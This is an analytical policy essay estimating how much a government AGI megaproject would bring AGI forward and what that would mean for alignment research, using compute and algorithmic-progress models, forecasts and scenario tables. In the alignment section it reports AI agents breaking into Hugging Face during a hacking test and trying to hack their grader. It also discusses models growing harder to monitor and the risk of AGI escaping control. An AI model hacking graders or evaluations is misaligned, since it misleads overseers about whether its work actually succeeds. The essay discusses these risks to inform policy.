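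How much Apollo sped up the first Moon landing depends on the baseline. NASA's 1959 plan put a landing some time after 1970, so Apollo may have brought it forward by only a few years. But President Eisenhower hadn't agreed to pay for that plan, and nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972. Without the Cold War competition that led Kennedy to set his deadline, the first landing might have come decades later.

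Japan's Fifth Generation computer project shows how a state can spend years on the wrong approach. Over ten years from 1982, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about $400 million on computers that would reason using formal logic. Rival companies lent researchers to a joint institute to pursue this one approach, which turned out to matter much less than its planners had expected. The institute built working machines, but by then ordinary computers had become much faster and few customers wanted the specialised ones.

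Starting in May 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme, backed six vaccines based on three technologies. It paid companies to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, so production could overlap with trials. The trials still had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines that December, but the programme fell well short of its goal for early doses.

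The first Covid-19 vaccine that American regulators authorised came from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Pfizer had taken no American money for development, only an advance order for doses. Moderna had taken both development money and an advance order, and regulators authorised its vaccine a week later. Federal money therefore probably did more to increase the supply of vaccines than to make the first one available sooner. An AGI project could have a similarly modest effect on timing, because private developers are already trying to build AGI as quickly as they can.

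### How much of the remaining work is engineering?

Levin and Maas's condition for a successful sprint is that most of the remaining work is engineering that teams can do in parallel. AI in 2026 partly meets this condition. Money clearly matters, and thousands of people can work on chips, software and practice tasks at once. Small experiments give quick results, though the largest runs take months.

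The relationship between resources and results is less clear. OpenAI could predict how GPT-4.5's errors in predicting text would fall as it used more compute, but not what new abilities people would notice. The larger run also didn't give the company a clear commercial success. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and hadn't decided whether to keep offering it to developers. GPT-4.5's technical paper initially described the model as not being at the frontier, but OpenAI deleted that line within hours.

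The atomic bomb was easier to plan for in this respect, because physicists knew roughly how much enriched uranium they needed and an explosion would show that they had succeeded. No one knows how much training compute AGI would require, or whether any amount would be enough with current methods.

GPT-4.5's developers also said that, for some kinds of data, the supply of data had replaced compute as the limit. They expected progress from many small improvements in how efficiently models learn, perhaps 10% from one and 20% from another. A large organisation could search for these in parallel. If AGI instead needs a new idea about how to learn from far fewer examples, as people do, a bigger budget would help much less. Levin and Maas acknowledge that governments could make nine premature attempts for every one that works.

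AGI therefore looks more like an engineering problem than it did in 2020, but less so than the atomic bomb did in 1942. A project should keep some researchers on methods its main plan doesn't depend on, even if this slows that plan slightly.

### Merging the companies

The strongest argument for a merger is that rival developers spend a lot of money finding out the same things. OpenAI's research compute, including experiments and final training runs, cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its competitors were doing similar work in secret. If five developers each ran the same $1 billion set of experiments, a merged project could run it once and spend the other $4 billion on something new.

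They could also combine methods that only one of them knows. If this made the merged project's training twice as efficient as the leader's, the gain would equal half a year of compute growth at 4x a year. The real gain might be smaller because ideas already spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends. Harris and Harris, who were independent researchers at the time, say they were hearing about confidential training runs as early as 2020.

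In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting companies try different ones, whereas under government control officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He objects to public ownership of shares as well as outright nationalisation. As an argument about speed, his objection to share ownership goes too far, since a government could own shares and leave research decisions alone. His argument applies much better to a full merger.

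Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because Anthropic was beating it at coding and customers could switch. A state monopoly that had planned a giant training run might have stuck with it. Outsiders can also find better methods, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, where Harris and Harris credit three fairly simple techniques with making training more than ten times as efficient. A single American project would lose some independent attempts like this.

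In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose an open programme modelled on Apollo instead. Chessen is a fellow at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that restricting access to knowledge about AGI would probably fail and would stifle American progress. They would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, which could help if current methods stop working. But much of the programme would go to education, health care, energy and helping businesses use AI. Those may be better uses of public money, but most wouldn't make AGI arrive sooner.

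Any merger would also take time. Google announced in April 2023 that it was combining its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and released its first Gemini models that December. Those laboratories already had the same owner and used the same chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have different software and hardware, and their leaders have competed with one another for years. Their staff would need to agree on whose methods to use, and some of the best might leave.

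The government could avoid much of this by keeping the teams separate. It could give each a share of the pooled chips, require them to exchange results every few months and move compute towards whichever was doing best. Some experiments would still overlap, but one team's mistake wouldn't stop the whole project. If a full merger took eight months and research ran at half speed throughout, the project would lose four of the twelve months it hoped to gain by pooling.

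## How many years earlier would AGI arrive?

If companies would otherwise build AGI in the early 2030s, a megaproject approved in 2027 would probably bring it forward by about half a year, and at best by about a year. If they would otherwise build it in 2028, the project would start too late to help. These gains are smaller than the published estimates, which count years of compute growth. AI also improves through better methods, so two years of compute growth produces only about one year of AI progress.

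### Effective compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Effective compute combines these savings with the chips themselves:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, algorithmic efficiency doubles. With the same compute, the developer can then train a model that would previously have needed twice as much. The term "algorithmic" is loose, since better training data counts too.

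To measure AI progress, the compute-only formula needs the growth of algorithms as well:

years gained = ln(compute multiplier) / ln(compute growth × algorithmic growth)

Suppose that each year training compute grows 4x and algorithms independently become 3x as efficient. Effective compute then grows 12x a year. A project with ten times the leading company's compute gains ln(10) / ln(12), or 0.9 years. Ignoring algorithmic progress would raise the estimate to 1.7 years.

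On the same assumptions, Berg and Ho's estimate falls from two years to 1.1. Their headline run's gain over a baseline starting from Grok 3 falls from 1.6 years to 0.9.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

The rate is very uncertain. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists similar estimates, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

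Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6x a year when the size of the model and its dataset stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6x from its main statistical model. Comparing models directly gives a median of about 10x and a range of 2x to 400x, but the paper calls that method quite unreliable.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews this research and gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He admits that his guess might change for trivial reasons. The highest figures, 16x to 60x, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established AI safety organisation.

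The table shows what each rate would mean for a project, assuming that training compute grows 4x a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain from four times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Gundlach | 15 months | 9 months |
| 3x | 2024 study | 11 months | 7 months |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 months | 5 months |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 7 months | 5 months |
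| 16x | MIRI, low end | 7 months | 4 months |
| 60x | MIRI, high end | 5 months | 3 months |

The last two rows probably understate the gain. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and some of that fall comes from distillation, which wouldn't help a project that was already ahead. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

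The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses slightly different figures, with training compute growing about 5x a year and algorithms improving 2x to 6x a year. At those rates, ten times the compute would gain eight months to a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, provides a check that doesn't require estimating algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of 6.5 index points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Ten times the compute therefore equals about a year of progress, and four times equals about seven months. However, the slope comes from comparing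 existing models, and the bigger ones may also have had better methods, in which case the gain from compute alone is smaller.

### When better algorithms need more compute

The formula assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate whatever happened to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found strong signs that this is wrong.

Researchers started with a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The 2024 study had estimated a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, so most of that gain had to come from something other than the improvements they tested.

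They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Extending these results to the compute that developers used in 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360x. The switch to transformers accounted for 352x, and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gain. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale, so much of the apparent progress from new inventions may come from using a few old ones in ever larger training runs.

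Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated very far, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to around 10²³ FLOP. They also didn't test improvements in post-training, which have mattered a lot since 2024. Still, nobody has a better experimental breakdown of where the gains came from.

If this is right, a project that trained a larger model would also get some extra algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If compute and algorithmic quality each grow 4x a year, capability grows 16x a year. If methods suited to much larger runs already exist, ten times the compute makes the project's model 100 times as capable. Its lead is then ln(100) / ln(16), or 1.7 years, the same as in the compute-only formula. If nobody has found those methods yet, the model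 is only ten times as capable, and the lead is 0.8 years.

### A model of what happens when compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat algorithmic progress as a result of compute. They measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

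Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experiment compute)^λ

F converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the second equation, more experiments produce faster progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times that rate.

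Training and experiment compute have grown roughly together. The growth of the time horizon is therefore

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates since 2019, which implies that γ has stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

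If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes for models trained with the same methods at different sizes. The researchers tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes, and estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size suited its dataset.

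This is weak support for the model because it covers only two families of models and the line seems to flatten at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive either.

OpenAI's own spending projections show compute growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. If the flattening is real, delays would be longer. The one-week milestone at 50% reliability, for example, would slip by seven years instead of two.

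The model assumes that only experiment compute limits algorithmic progress, so even a huge workforce of AI researchers would not speed it up without more chips. This rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop being accurate if such a loop began.

### Can the model run in reverse?

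The equations apply equally to speeding up and slowing down. A project that gained ten times the compute and kept it would first benefit from a larger training run. It would also have ten times the compute for experiments, and the methods those experiments produced would gradually add to its lead. The lead would eventually reach the full 1.7 years, because the extra chips would have increased both parts of effective compute.

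Human researchers reduce this somewhat. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model, using estimates for OpenAI: researchers have a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute 0.33, λ/β is 0.95, and the number of staff grows 1.6x a year. On those figures, a 1% rise in compute eventually raises effective compute by 1.31%, and the growing workforce adds about 0.30 to its yearly logarithmic growth. The lead from ten times the compute is then:

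(1.31 × ln 10) / (1.31 × ln 4 + 0.30) = 1.4 years

For four times the compute, the same calculation gives ten months.

These results wouldn't change if returns to scale flattened, since a company catching up with the project would face the same flattening. How long the project has its extra chips matters more. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment in algorithms takes months, and a developer still has to train a new model before anyone can use the improvements. A project that had its extra chips for only half a year would get little more than the immediate gain.

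The effects of slowing and speeding up compute growth are also less symmetrical in reality than in the model's equations. When compute growth slows, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully. When compute suddenly increases tenfold, the same researchers have to design ten times as many experiments, and the largest ones still have to run one after another. The evidence comes from years of steady growth, with no sudden jump of this kind. The model's 1.4 years is therefore better treated as an upper estimate than a central one.

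### A one-off jump or lasting faster growth

Pooling compute gives a project a one-off lead of some number of months, while a lasting increase in compute growth adds to the lead every year. If a government could permanently raise compute growth from 4x to 5x a year, AI progress would gain about one month each year if algorithms improved independently of compute, or two months if they kept pace with it.

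The jump in compute also leaves less room for later growth. A leading company can increase its compute quickly by getting a larger share of the world's chips, but a project that has already pooled the country's chips can't do that again. Suppose the project starts with four times the leader's compute. Its compute then grows 2.5x a year, in line with world chip output, while the leader's would have kept growing 4x a year. At those rates, the leader would catch up in just under three years. In practice, the leader would probably run short of chips before then, so some of the project's lead would last.

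The same happens with ideas. In the model used by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency depends on all the research anyone has done so far. A surge of experiments in 2028 would put the project ahead, but if compute kept growing, the experiments of the next few years would dwarf it. Other researchers would eventually have found most of the same improvements.

A jump could have lasting effects if it started a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes fast research from research that amplifies itself. In its simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether research amplifies itself, which depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

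When the model includes several organisations, shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. A merged project could strengthen or weaken this feedback, because it would make sharing easier among its own teams, but strict secrecy would cut off everyone else.

### When a bigger training run disappoints

GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, performed about as well as Grok 4. Grok 4 had come out a month earlier and used about five times as much compute as GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. Algorithms didn't improve fivefold in a month, so the gap came from differences between the two companies' methods. At 3x a year, a factor of five equals about 18 months of algorithmic progress. A project with five times the leader's compute but methods 18 months behind would therefore have no lead.

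Ho also points out that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data probably explains this. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully chosen, often artificial examples, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data and practice tasks. More chips would help a project generate and test such data, but people would still have to decide what the model needed to learn.

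This is decent evidence against spending the whole budget on one enormous model. It's weaker evidence against spending on compute in general, because developers need a lot of compute to find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs in 2024. GPT-5 was cheaper to train partly because OpenAI had already paid for the experiments that led to better methods.

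A project with four times the compute could spend the extra on a larger training run or on experiments. A training run four times as large would use four times the effective compute, equivalent to about seven months of progress. Suppose the project instead spent the extra compute on experiments and doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose 9x a year instead of 3x. After 15 months, the better methods would match the gain from the larger run, and the advantage would keep growing for as long as the faster progress lasted. Since final runs use a small part of the total compute, the project could do some of both.

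### When AI does the research

Extra compute becomes more useful as AI takes over AI research, because chips can then run AI researchers as well as experiments. This shift has already started. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

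People disagree about how far this can go without more chips. The argument is mostly about how well AI researchers can substitute for experiments. In a model that economists use for workers and machines, a number called ρ measures this. When ρ is negative, adding workers without machines raises output only up to a ceiling. If researchers and compute have equal weight, the ceilings for algorithmic research are:

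| ρ | Fastest possible research with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times the current speed |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Studies of other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that for AI research it is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute wouldn't become a serious limit until late in the process.

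Forethought, a research organisation, gives several reasons. Those studies measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. They could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Forethought also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

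Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Ho is more sceptical and gives an improvement of that size about a 15% chance.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today. They multiply three numbers:

- how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run for each 1% increase in research effort, which they put at about 1%;
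- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which is 6.5 on their scale.

Progress would accelerate by itself if the product were above 1. For that to happen, the middle number would have to be above 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Anthropic's staff said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. AI gave engineers little clear benefit in early 2025, and the best Claude models had gained 16 points since then, so the staff's estimate works out to a 9% productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the effect. The feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain itself so far, although it is getting stronger.

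They also cite an experiment in which METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer.

These findings don't refute Forethought, whose argument is about AI good enough to replace researchers completely. But Forethought mainly discusses the compute needed for experiments. If better algorithms show their full benefit only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, AI researchers would also need more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and that AI working with a fixed supply might avoid this limit by looking for different ones. For now, the experiments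 better support the view that compute will remain a limit.

A megaproject would ease that limit. In the economists' model, four times the compute for experiments, with the same human researchers, would make algorithmic research 1.6 to 2 times as fast for any ρ between −1 and 0. If AI did all the research, four times the compute could run four times as many experiments and four times as many AI researchers, so research would be up to four times as fast whatever the value of ρ. The real increase would be smaller, because many researchers working at once duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for others.

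Private developers would also benefit from AI researchers, so while the feedback stays below the threshold, it speeds up the baseline along with the project and adds little to the lead. If the feedback crossed the threshold, a project that was already ahead could keep its lead, but one that was still collecting chips could bring AGI forward only slightly. For example, if the growth rate of effective compute tripled, having four times the compute would save about two months instead of seven. In a 2025 survey by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance of a tripling by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%.

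### When forecasters expect AGI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of short AI timelines. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

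In its August update, the group judged that AI had been progressing at 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. If progress continued at 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, was less confident, giving it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

These dates are too early to use directly for AGI. An automated coder might still be worse than people at many other kinds of work, and the forecasts assume that governments and companies go as fast as they technically can. But AI that could do most programming might soon help to develop the missing abilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

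The performance of current models gives some reason to expect a longer wait for AGI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Cotra's original median of around 2050 is now among the later estimates in the debate. According to Epoch AI, her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. A date around 2050 would be more plausible if current methods stopped producing progress or investors stopped paying for more compute.

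### One project and three timelines

Suppose the government approves a project in the middle of 2027. Signing contracts and bringing the teams together takes six months, so the pooled chips start work in January 2028. Preparing, training and testing the first large model takes another year, until January 2029. The project starts with four times the leading company's compute but loses four months of progress to the merger.

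If AGI was due in late 2028 without the project, the project's first large model would come too late to help. The project could use its chips for experiments during 2028, and if this made algorithmic research 1.6 to 2 times as fast, it would gain three to five months by the end of November, roughly the time it lost in the merger. It would also need to put the new methods into a finished model before the date when the companies would have reached AGI without the project. If AGI was due in the first half of 2028, the project would probably delay it.

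A government that believed this timeline could do better by leaving the teams where they were and giving them more chips. But contracts signed in the second half of 2027 would still have only about a year to make a difference.

**AGI at the start of 2032.** The project would have four years to use its compute and could train several generations of models. By then the multiplier could have fallen to between two and four, and the leading company's growth could have slowed towards the chip supply's growth rate of about 2.5x a year.

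If algorithms improved 3x a year regardless of experiment compute, the project would gain four to eight months. If they depended mostly on experiment compute, as in the extended model from Whitfill and colleagues, it would gain seven to fifteen months. Subtracting the four months lost to the merger leaves a gain of zero to eleven months, with a midpoint of about half a year. To maintain a high multiplier, the project would have to keep buying chips after 2028. Paying for new memory and packaging lines in 2027 would help more in this timeline than in the first, because the lines would have time to open.

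If AGI would otherwise arrive around 2050, a crash programme that ended in the early 2030s would make almost no difference. By 2050 its chips would have been obsolete for years, and later research would have overtaken its discoveries. It might leave behind some chip factories and power stations.

A project that continued for two decades could matter much more, depending on why AGI was taking so long. If private spending had levelled off and a dollar bought only 30% more computing power each year, a company would take just over five years to quadruple its compute. A project that already had four times the company's compute would be that far ahead if algorithms advanced only with compute, or about one year ahead if they kept improving 3x a year independently. If AGI instead required an idea that nobody had thought of, the extra compute might save very little time. Twenty years of spending at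 0.4% of 2026 GDP would cost about $2.6 trillion.

| AGI without the project | Gain before subtracting the merger | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 3–5 months | Between a 1-month delay and a 1-month gain |
| Start of 2032 | 4–15 months | 0–11 months |
| 2050, project ends in the early 2030s | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2050, project continues with four times the compute | 1–5 years if compute is the limit | About four months less |

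A project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo, with a few years of very high spending, would therefore matter most if AGI would otherwise arrive between about 2029 and the early 2030s. The project would have its first large models by then and might still have more compute than any company. If Congress took an extra year to approve it, those models would arrive in January 2030, and the project would miss the first year of that period.

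## What would the acceleration mean for alignment work?

If a megaproject brought AGI forward by half a year, alignment researchers would probably lose more than half a year of work at today's rate, because their effort is likely to keep growing until AGI arrives. Extra compute could make up some of the loss if AI can do much of the research. A megaproject might even give researchers more time than they would otherwise have, if it got far enough ahead of every rival to slow down before the last steps to AGI. For that to happen, China would have to speed up very little in response, and the government would have to use its lead to work on safety.

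### Why the last year counts for more

Suppose researchers do one unit of alignment work this year and increase their effort by 50% a year. Over four years they do:

1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 = 8.125 units

If AGI arrives a year sooner, they do only 4.75 units. They lose a quarter of the time but 42% of the work. The 50% is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the loss depends heavily on it:

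| Yearly growth in alignment effort | Work lost if four years become three | Work lost if four years become three and a half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 32% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 23% |
| 100% | 53% | 31% |

The last column is closer to what a project approved in 2027 could do if AGI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s.

These percentages leave out everything researchers learned before the four years began. If effort had already been growing 50% a year for decades, the final year would account for a third of all alignment work ever done, which is still more than the quarter of the four-year period that it takes up.

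Alignment work done later may also teach researchers more. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, so extra time is worth much more now.

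If he's right, both the date of AGI and the time researchers get with each generation of models matter. Suppose the first models that behave enough like AGI to be worth studying would arrive in January 2030, two years before AGI. A project that brought both forward by six months would still leave two years between them. Researchers would lose six months of work on weaker models, probably the least useful of their work.

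Pooling would shift some dates more than others, though. A project that suddenly had four times the leading company's compute could jump about seven months ahead in its first large training run, and researchers would not get to study the models it skipped. The project could train those models anyway and wait for the safety results, but it would lose some of the speed it was created to provide.

Better models don't shorten the time it takes to pass laws, negotiate treaties or carry out inspections. A legislature, for example, will need about as long to hold hearings in 2031 as it did in 2021. Amodei wants the extra time partly for public debate about how society should use AI.

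### Can AI do the late work?

If AGI came earlier, AIs that can do research would too, and some of them could work on alignment. In the example above, the third year is now the last before AGI, and people would do 2.25 units of work in it. To make up for the lost fourth year, the total for the third year would have to be 5.625 units, or 2.5 times as much.

If the project has four times the compute and half of the alignment work grows in proportion to it, the total in that year is:

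2.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.625 units

That exactly replaces the lost year. If only a quarter of the work grows with compute, researchers get 21% less done than they would have without the project. If all of it does, they get about 40% more done.

This calculation favors automation because it treats the two halves as separate jobs. If people have to check each result before the AI can start the next experiment, the automated half has to wait for the human half. By Amdahl's law, making half the work four times as fast speeds up the whole by only 1.6 times. Total alignment work would then be 25% lower than without the project.

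The calculation also assumes that alignment gets a fixed share of the chips. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and promised alignment work 20% of the compute it had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later. A government in a hurry might also be tempted to move chips from alignment to training.

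If five companies that each use 5% of their chips for alignment merge into one project that also uses 5%, the total compute for alignment stays the same. The benefit of pooling comes from concentrating all of that compute on the models most likely to become AGI, and from letting researchers see results that companies now keep to themselves.

Automated research is most useful where people can easily tell whether an answer is right. An AI system can run thousands of variations on an experiment and keep the one with the best score, but the score may not measure what its designers wanted. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Amodei, they also tried to hack the grader that was evaluating them. An AI alignment researcher that behaved like this could report excellent progress on a method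 that doesn't work, and people might not notice until they relied on it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help produce a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and that progress in alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up by itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Researchers could therefore have more AI assistants as AGI gets closer but find it harder to know which to trust.

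It isn't clear how much AI already speeds up AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). AI may speed up development more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If Pachocki's explanation also holds outside OpenAI, a megaproject would add to the main cause of the acceleration that now worries him.

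### How a project could create time

A developer can slow down for about as long as its lead over the next one before a rival, which may be less careful, gets to AGI first. The leads among the American developers are small, so each has little time to slow down, even if all of them would like more.

Merging the leading American companies would remove the closest rivals. Suppose that without a megaproject, the leading company would reach AGI in January 2032 and a second would get there two months later. Suppose also that Chinese developers stay six and a half months behind the leader, roughly where they are now, and that the project could reach AGI six months earlier than the leading company would have.

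| Case | Leader could reach AGI | Nearest rival could reach AGI | Time the leader can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No megaproject | January 2032 | March 2032 | 2 months |
| Megaproject, and China doesn't respond | July 2031 | Mid-July 2032 | About a year |
| China speeds up by six months | July 2031 | Mid-January 2032 | 6.5 months |
| China also steals methods worth four months | July 2031 | Mid-September 2031 | 2.5 months |

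In the second case, the project could stop just short of AGI in July 2031, spend a year on safety and still reach AGI first. AGI would then arrive in July 2032, half a year later than without the project, even though the project had sped up development.

In the last case, the project has about as little time to spare as the leading company would have had, and AGI could arrive up to half a year sooner. That is clearly worse for alignment work than having no project.

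Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives a sense of what these amounts of time could buy. His plans differ mainly in how much political will there is to deal with the risk of misaligned AI:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, and allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI develops slowly.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and spends it on safety.
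- Plan C depends on a leading company using its own lead of two to nine months.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

Plan C ends in a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which developers let AI systems take over the safety work before checking those systems as well as they would like. Without a megaproject, the two months in the table put the leading company at the bottom of Plan C. A megaproject that China ignored would barely reach Plan B, and none of the four cases comes close to Plan A.

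Greenblatt's plans concern the gap between the leader and its rivals, which can widen because the leader speeds up or because the rivals slow down. Slowing the rivals is better for alignment because it doesn't make AGI possible any sooner. If keeping chips and stolen models out of China widens the gap by six months, the leader can spend that time on safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants controls of this kind, along with measures to stop others from distilling American models. A megaproject could help prevent distillation by keeping its best models private.

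For a leader in Greenblatt's Plan C, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* favours saving most of the lead for the period just before handoff. The leader would accept some risk of losing control of earlier systems in return for more time to make the handoff safe. This is reasonable if researchers learn the most from the latest models, but it leaves little room for error. A leader that is six months ahead but could be wrong by three months about its rival's progress can safely use only three months of its lead.

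### How China might respond

Hadshar and Davidson (2024) suggest in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a faster American project might reduce racing, because a wider lead would put the United States under less pressure, or might lead China to accelerate its own work and cancel the advantage. They don't estimate the lead or the response in years, so their argument can't settle which effect would be larger. China's shortage of chips limits how far it could respond with its own compute, but it would need hardly any chips to steal from the American project.

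A single project could be easier to protect, since spies would have fewer organisations to break into. But that advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a merged project could employ as many people as the companies it replaced, and the government could help secure two or three separate developers to the same standard.

In their summary for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson say it's very unclear whether centralisation would be good overall, but they tentatively guess it would be bad because it would concentrate too much power. This also matters for alignment, because a system that does exactly what its owner intends is only as safe as the owner. A single project would also have no competitors to expose its mistakes or hire employees who objected.

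On the other hand, every extra project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of building an AGI that escaped control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. A single project would be safer if it could keep its own risk well below 41%. The risks aren't independent, because the developers use similar methods, so the difference between one project and five is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

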